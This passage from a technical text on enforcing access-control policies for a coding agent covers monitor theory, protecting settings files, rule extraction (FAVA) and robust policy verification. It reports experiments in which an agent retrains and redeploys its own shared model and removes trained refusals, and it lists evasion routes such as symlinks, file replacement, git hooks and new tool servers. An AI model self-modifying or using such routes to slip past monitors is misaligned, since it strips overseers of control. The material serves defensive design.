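For the coding agent, the operator can require proof for tools, as in R16, and testing for the standing instructions, where no formal model exists:

```
R17  permit agent propose(r) instructions
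         then trial := trial + r
R18  permit monitor keep(r) instructions
         when r in trial and improves(r) and harmsNone(r)
         then instructions := instructions + r
R19  forbid lineage write evidence
```

Here `improves` and `harmsNone` are the gate's two conditions, and `evidence` covers the test cases, the scoring program, the pass marks and the results. The test cases must be separate from the repository's own tests. The monitor should run each trial on a copy of the repository, because a candidate rule has to be in force during its trial and could otherwise cause irreversible damage.

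For these rules to work, grant G's ceiling must also be changed to allow proposals to change the instructions, and its envelope needs new labels for proved tools and tested instructions. Otherwise, the monitor will suspend the grant after the first such tool or instruction. An instruction that passes the test by luck can still make the agent work badly, but it cannot raise the agent's authority above the ceiling. To catch a slow decline like the one with GPT-5.6 Luna, the operator can regularly compare the agent with a copy without the learned instructions.

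## What a specification misses in an open environment

The coding agent's policy names things the operator knew about when writing it, such as the memory file, the tool registry and the log. In an open environment, tools, services, components and parties appear that the specification does not list. Most software projects are open in this sense. A new plugin may bring its own settings file, another team may connect an agent that comments on the code, and a supplier may change what a service does.

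The earlier proofs remain valid in an open environment, but additions to it can make their premises false. The argument about `registry_writers`, for instance, depends on the matrix including every file the harness reads. Even when the specification lists everything, no monitor can enforce every kind of rule.

### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and can do nothing except stop it. Each run of the program is a sequence of steps, and the policy counts some runs as acceptable and others as unacceptable. When the monitor considers stopping a run, it has seen only the beginning. It should stop the run only if nothing that happens later could make it acceptable. The monitor can therefore enforce the policy only if

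*every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable*

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, which informally means that something bad never happens. R5 is an example, because once the agent has altered the log, nothing it does later undoes the breach. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to detect the bad step in time, and Rice's theorem rules that out for many questions about what a tool will do.

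"The agent eventually installs every security update" is a different kind of policy, called a liveness property. However long the agent has waited, it could still install the update later, so the monitor never has grounds to stop it. Other policies can't be checked from a single run, which is all the monitor observes. For example, whether the agent's messages reveal a secret depends on what it would have sent if the secret had been different. Labels like Tether's replace the secrecy policy with a stricter safety property that a monitor can check.

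The deadline in R4 turns the duty into a safety property, because once 24 hours pass without the update, nothing can undo the breach. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce R4. It can't keep the clock from reaching hour 24, and stopping the agent before it makes the update would guarantee the breach.

In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors with more powers. Their suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue, as the coding agent's monitor does when it denies a request. An insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. Each monitor's output must obey the policy, and if the program already obeyed it, the monitor must not change the meaning of the program's actions.

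An edit automaton can also hold back an action. Suppose the company requires a written reason for every tool the agent adds. When the agent asks to add a tool, it has not yet broken the rule, because the reason may follow. An edit automaton holds the installation until the agent supplies the reason, then releases both. If the agent never supplies one, the tool is not installed. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to either end a run that might have complied or allow the installation without knowing whether a reason will follow.

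Holding actions back works less well for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent usually needs the result of one action to choose the next. If an agent has to try a tool before it can explain why it needs it, an installation held back until the agent gives a reason will wait forever. The operator would do better to require the reason before the agent requests the installation, and that requirement is a safety property.

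Insertion is more useful for R4, because the monitor can install the update itself shortly before the deadline:

```
R20  permit monitor install(u) tools
         when security(u) and signed(u) and not installed(u)
              and age(u) ≥ 23h
         then tools := tools updated by u
```

The operator programs the monitor to make this request as soon as the condition is true. The installation does not depend on the agent's grant, so it works even while grant G is suspended. If the duty had no deadline, the monitor would have to set its own time for stepping in, which would in effect be a deadline.

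Under R20, the monitor has to download and install software, so it contains more code that could be wrong, and every guarantee in the specification depends on that code. The method also works only for mechanical duties. A monitor cannot insert a good bug fix, and if it inserted the operator's decision under R10, nobody would have examined the update. For duties that are not mechanical, the operator has to rely on checking accountability in advance and detecting breaches afterwards.

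### Settings in ordinary files

Complete mediation is difficult when an agent's settings lie in ordinary files. Editable configuration determines the behaviour of OpenCode, a coding agent that works in a terminal or editor. Kunkel and Doosthosseini list its prompts, tool and server registries, permission policies, hooks and sub-agents as parts of its control plane. They add that a general-purpose harness has no fixed model of its surroundings, since its workspace depends on the task it is given. Its developers therefore cannot list in advance every file that will need protection.

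Suppose the monitor restricts a tool called `changeSettings` but lets the agent use `editFile` on any path. The agent can then edit the settings file as text. Checking the path against a list of protected names helps, but one file can have several names. The agent might create a link called `notes.txt` that leads to the settings file and write to the link. On Unix systems, an agent that can write to a folder can normally delete a read-only settings file in it and put a new one in its place, because permission to delete or replace a file comes from the folder.

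The repository also contains files that other programs run or take instructions from. Git can run scripts automatically when someone makes a commit, and by default it looks for them in a folder inside the repository's directory. Many build services read their instructions from a file in the repository and carry them out on another machine, with different credentials. A rule that lets the agent edit the source may also cover these files, and the agent could then cause effects that its monitor does not detect.

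The operator's best protection is to prevent the agent from writing to the files. Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in a vendor's risk catalogue, recommends write-protecting an agent's code and configuration, checking their integrity, keeping versions, and requiring approval for changes. The entry reports no tests, but the advice follows from how files work. The agent should run under an operating-system account that owns neither the settings files nor their folders.

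Listing the places where the agent may write is safer than listing the files it may not touch, because a settings file that arrives with a new plugin is then protected from the start. Build instructions have to stay in the repository, where the operator can make them read-only or have a person review each change before the build service uses it.

Pillar Security also advises blocking self-modification while the agent runs, which would rule out even the notes that R1 allows. For settings that the agent should be able to change, a typed operation is a better answer. R6, which lets the agent write the whole settings file, becomes:

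```
R6   permit agent set(k, v) settings
         when k in {temperature, answerLength} and inRange(k, v)
         then settings(k) := v
```

A separate process applies the change, so the agent needs no access to the file. Each request names one setting and one value, so its effect is much easier to judge than a shell command's, as the comparison of typed and shell tools in Tether showed. Grant G's ceiling should then contain `set(settings)` instead of `write(settings)`.

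File permissions do not cover every change to an agent's tools. Many agents find and call outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Kunkel and Doosthosseini cite a survey of the protocol which shows that finding tools, describing them and exposing them to the model are security decisions made before the model calls anything. Connecting to a new server can therefore give the agent new capabilities without changing any protected file, so the monitor has to treat the connection as a change to the tool registry.

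### A model that two programs share

An agent may also change itself through something that the specification describes as part of another system. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes an experiment on this. The researchers hosted an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. One instance powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both loaded the same stored copy of the model.

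The application translated plain requests into a query language called kelp, which the researchers had invented for the test. At first, it answered none of the held-out test queries correctly. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle those queries. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training tools, the model's weights and a way to deploy changes.

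An agent traced the problem to the model it shared with the application, trained that model further on new examples, and deployed the result. This repaired the application but also replaced the model that would run future instances of the agent. Irregular found that capable models proposed this kind of training even when nothing in the task or repository suggested it, though they completed the full update less reliably. They were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the problem had an obvious fix in the application's code.

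The experiment shows that the behaviour can arise from an ordinary request, but not how often it does in practice, because the researchers placed everything the agent needed within its reach. The agent also broke no rule. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model was Alibaba's Qwen, and the agent learned from the request that it had full shell access.

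The new model changed in ways that the repair did not require. The researchers had planted six invented values in the training data. TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce three of them without access to the original data: a fake API key, an email address and a home address.

In another test, they trained the shared model to refuse questions about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program that contained the competitors' names and generated training examples in a loop, so the model never had to answer the forbidden questions directly. Training on these examples removed the refusal. In both tests, the change affected every service and agent that used the shared model.

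The coding agent's policy could have the same gap. Suppose the company hosts its own model, the repository's application uses that model, and the weights are in the application's deployment folder. A rule for ordinary work lets the agent deploy new versions of the application. The access matrix has separate columns for `model` and `application`, although they refer to the same file, so the agent can write the model even though its cell for `model` is empty.

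Under grant G, the monitor would detect the change only if the fingerprint includes a hash of the weights. It would then suspend the grant, since the envelope has no label for a new model. A fingerprint that records only the model's name would stay the same if the new weights kept the old name. Even after a suspension, the application's users would keep receiving answers from the altered model until someone restored the old one.

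The operator can instead describe components by what the agent depends on:

```
R21  forbid lineage write c
         when loadedBy(c, lineage) and not named(c)
```

Here `loadedBy` is true of every file that the harness or the model's server loads for the agent, whatever its name. `named` exempts components such as the memory, which have their own rules. The monitor can find most of the loaded files by recording what the harness and the server open when they start.

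This record contains the shared weights, but not the data that a scheduled job will use to retrain the model next month. To cover that data, the operator has to trace each file back to whatever produces it. If the operator also traced everything that influences the agent, the search would soon include the whole repository, because the agent reads the source code. A workable limit is to trace only what the system loads or processes automatically.

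Irregular recommends one control on whether an agent may change the model and another on how people evaluate and approve the result. Training and deployment may each be legitimate, but together they can produce lasting changes that nobody authorized. The operator could let the coding agent train a candidate model and leave deployment to a person.

Approval would still be difficult. The gate from the previous section would have recorded an improvement on kelp queries, and it would have detected the memorised API key only if someone had saved a case that tested for it. Data labels can help keep secrets out of the training data, which is more reliable than looking for them afterwards.

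### From instructions to rules

Operators usually start from instructions in ordinary language, which someone has to turn into formal rules. Misreadings can be serious. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken safeguards. When a monitor enforces the formal rules, an agent gains no authority from its own reading of an instruction. But if a language model writes those rules from the same instructions, it may make the same mistake.

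*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public repositories. In 90% of the repositories, the files contained rules about order, such as running the tests before a commit. More than 40% had nested conditions. A list of allowed tools cannot express such rules, so the researchers built a system that derives more detailed rules from text.

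FAVA works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the task and extracts its intent, the protected assets, the actions, the obligations and the possible destinations of data. It links each item to the passage it came from.
2. An ordinary program turns the result into a permission graph, whose points are data sources, tool calls and destinations, and whose arrows show how data and conditions pass between them.
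3. A solver checks the graph against the policy before each action that has an effect.
4. A gateway allows or blocks the action, and adds what happened to the graph.

Write *H(v, ℓ)* if data with label *ℓ* reaches point *v*, and *A(v, c)* if the action at *v* receives capability *c*. A ban on sending secrets over the network is then

*for every v: ¬(H(v, secret) ∧ A(v, send))*

and a rule that commits require passing tests is

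*A(v, commit) → Seen(tests passed, v)*

where *Seen* is true only if an earlier event in the graph established that the tests passed. The solver looks for a way to grant the capabilities an action needs without breaking any such formula. If there is none, it returns the path that causes the violation.

Zhang and colleagues show that this check is sound for a finite graph, so any capabilities it grants obey every rule in the formal policy. A blocked action also stays blocked if the graph gains only data labels. These guarantees assume that every security-relevant effect passes through the gateway, that the programs carrying out actions never exceed the granted capabilities, and that the translation of the policy is right. They do not cover the first step, in which a language model extracts the rules. If the model misses a rule about tests, the graph lacks that condition and the solver approves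 the commit. This happened in one of the paper's cases, where the extraction missed a repository's own requirements for tests and exports.

The researchers tested FAVA on 801 cases. The last column below is a calculation from their counts, and gives the score of a guard that simply refuses everything:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed | Correct decisions | Correct if everything is refused |
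|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench (instructions in repositories) | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety (general agent tasks) | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded events | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| Total | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the first two sets, where FAVA relied on ordinary language, it did no better than refusing everything and allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. It was perfect on the other two, but the benchmark supplied evidence with the recorded events, so that set mainly tests the checker, not extraction. The results fit the researchers' conclusion that future work should improve extraction rather than change the solver's decision rule.

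Some of FAVA's mistakes came from failing to tell who had said what. When an agent wrote an apology that quoted an insult, for example, FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. In other cases, it mistook safe local operations for transfers to outside destinations. Preparing the rules took about 19 seconds per task, and a typical check then took less than a millisecond, so speed was not the problem.

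A person can review the extracted rules before they take effect, and FAVA's links to the original text make this easier. But a missing rule has no link, so the reviewer also has to check that each sentence of the instructions has produced a rule or needs none. It also helps to see the rules' consequences instead of formulas. For example, the search algorithm for SMP could show the operator a sequence of requests that the draft rules would allow. A person who overlooks a missing condition in a formula may still notice from this sequence that the agent can publish untested code.

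### Decisions that are still open

A specification may also be incomplete because people have not yet made some decisions. Most verification tools need a finished policy, so the operator would have to check every possible outcome separately and repeat the work after each change. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) instead checks for robust properties, which are guarantees that hold however the pending decisions turn out and whatever rules people add later.

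The method treats a policy *P* as a set of rules for deriving facts. A policy *Q* extends *P* if it contains all the rules of *P* and perhaps others. *P* supports a single fact if the fact follows from its rules. For compound statements, the definitions look at every possible extension:

- *P* supports *φ ⇒ ψ* if every extension of *P* that supports *φ* also supports *ψ*;
- *P* supports *φ ⊕ ψ* if, in every extension *Q*, any single fact that follows from *φ* and also follows from *ψ* already follows from *Q* alone.

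The second definition is for pending choices. Suppose a conference will choose its chair from Alice, Bob and Carol, and the organisers want to be sure in advance that whoever becomes chair cannot review their own paper. With ⊕, the organisers only need to show that this consequence follows from each alternative. If Dave later becomes a candidate, they have to check only his case. The usual meanings of "or" don't help here, because one requires a finished situation in which somebody is the chair, and the other requires a proof that a particular person is.

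For the coding agent, the operator may not have decided whether an employee or a contractor will sign updates, but wants the signer to be independent of the agent:

```
independent ← signer(employee)
independent ← signer(contractor)
```

If the policy supports `signer(employee) ⊕ signer(contractor)`, then `independent` follows now, although the policy does not yet determine who the signer is.

A policy has infinitely many extensions, so no program could check them all one at a time. Gheorghiu reduces the question to a search for a proof in a logic-programming language, and proves that the reduction is sound and complete. He also proves that a robust property still holds after any addition to the policy. The proof assumes that people add rules but never withdraw them, and that whatever follows from the rules now will still follow later.

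That assumption determines which guarantees in the running example can be robust. Under deny-overrides, no addition can overturn a refusal from an explicit `forbid` rule such as R5, but some additions can overturn permissions and default denials.

R2 shows how easily people can mistake a temporary fact for a guarantee. While R2 was the only rule that let the agent add tools, every tool it added was signed. R16 then let it add unsigned tools that carried a proof. To keep signatures compulsory, an operator would have needed a rule such as `forbid agent add(t) tools when not signed(t)`, which would also have overridden R16.

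In practice, operators withdraw rules, and deleting a `forbid` rule removes every guarantee that relied on it. Robustness also does not help with things the rules fail to name. If a new service keeps a second log, R5 does not protect it, and only the default applies, until the operator has defined `log` as a class and someone has put the new file in that class.

### What default denial costs

In an open environment the default decides more requests than it would in a closed one. Suppose a share *p* of the unlisted requests are harmful. Let *H* be the average loss from allowing a harmful one, and *B* the average loss from refusing a harmless one. Refusing all of them is cheaper on average than allowing all of them if

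*pH > (1 − p)B*, which is the same as *p > B / (B + H)*

If a wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of someone's time and a harmful change takes 40 hours to undo, refusing unlisted requests wastes less time overall when more than about one in 240 (0.4%) is harmful. For a setting such as temperature, where a bad value might also waste ten minutes, the threshold is one half, so allowing the change usually wastes less time.

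The calculation leaves out two reasons to refuse unlisted actions and one reason to allow them. An attacker who knows the monitor allows unlisted actions will look for them, so *p* rises once the operator chooses that default. For changes to authority, *H* may have no useful upper limit, because the first such change can disable the checks on later ones. But people get tired of frequent refusals and grant broad permissions, which may do more harm than the refused actions would have.

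With FAVA's 69 wrong refusals, an agent could do almost none of its harmless tasks, and few people would keep using it. But FAVA has no way to ask a person and blocks whatever it classifies as sensitive or ambiguous, whereas the coding agent can turn a refusal into a proposal under R3a. A refusal then delays the task until the operator answers instead of ending it, though the operator has to spend time reviewing proposals.

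The operator can reduce refusals by applying default denial to effects instead of tools. The agent could use any tool on a disposable copy of the repository, without access to the network or to credentials. The monitor would intervene only when an action would have an effect outside the copy, such as changing a real file or contacting another machine. New tools appear every week, but they mostly produce the same few kinds of effect, so a list of permitted effects goes out of date more slowly than a list of tools.

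Requests to outside services are the hardest case for this approach. On the agent's side they all look like network messages, but their effects depend on the service that receives them. The operator still has to approve each service individually and review it again when it changes.
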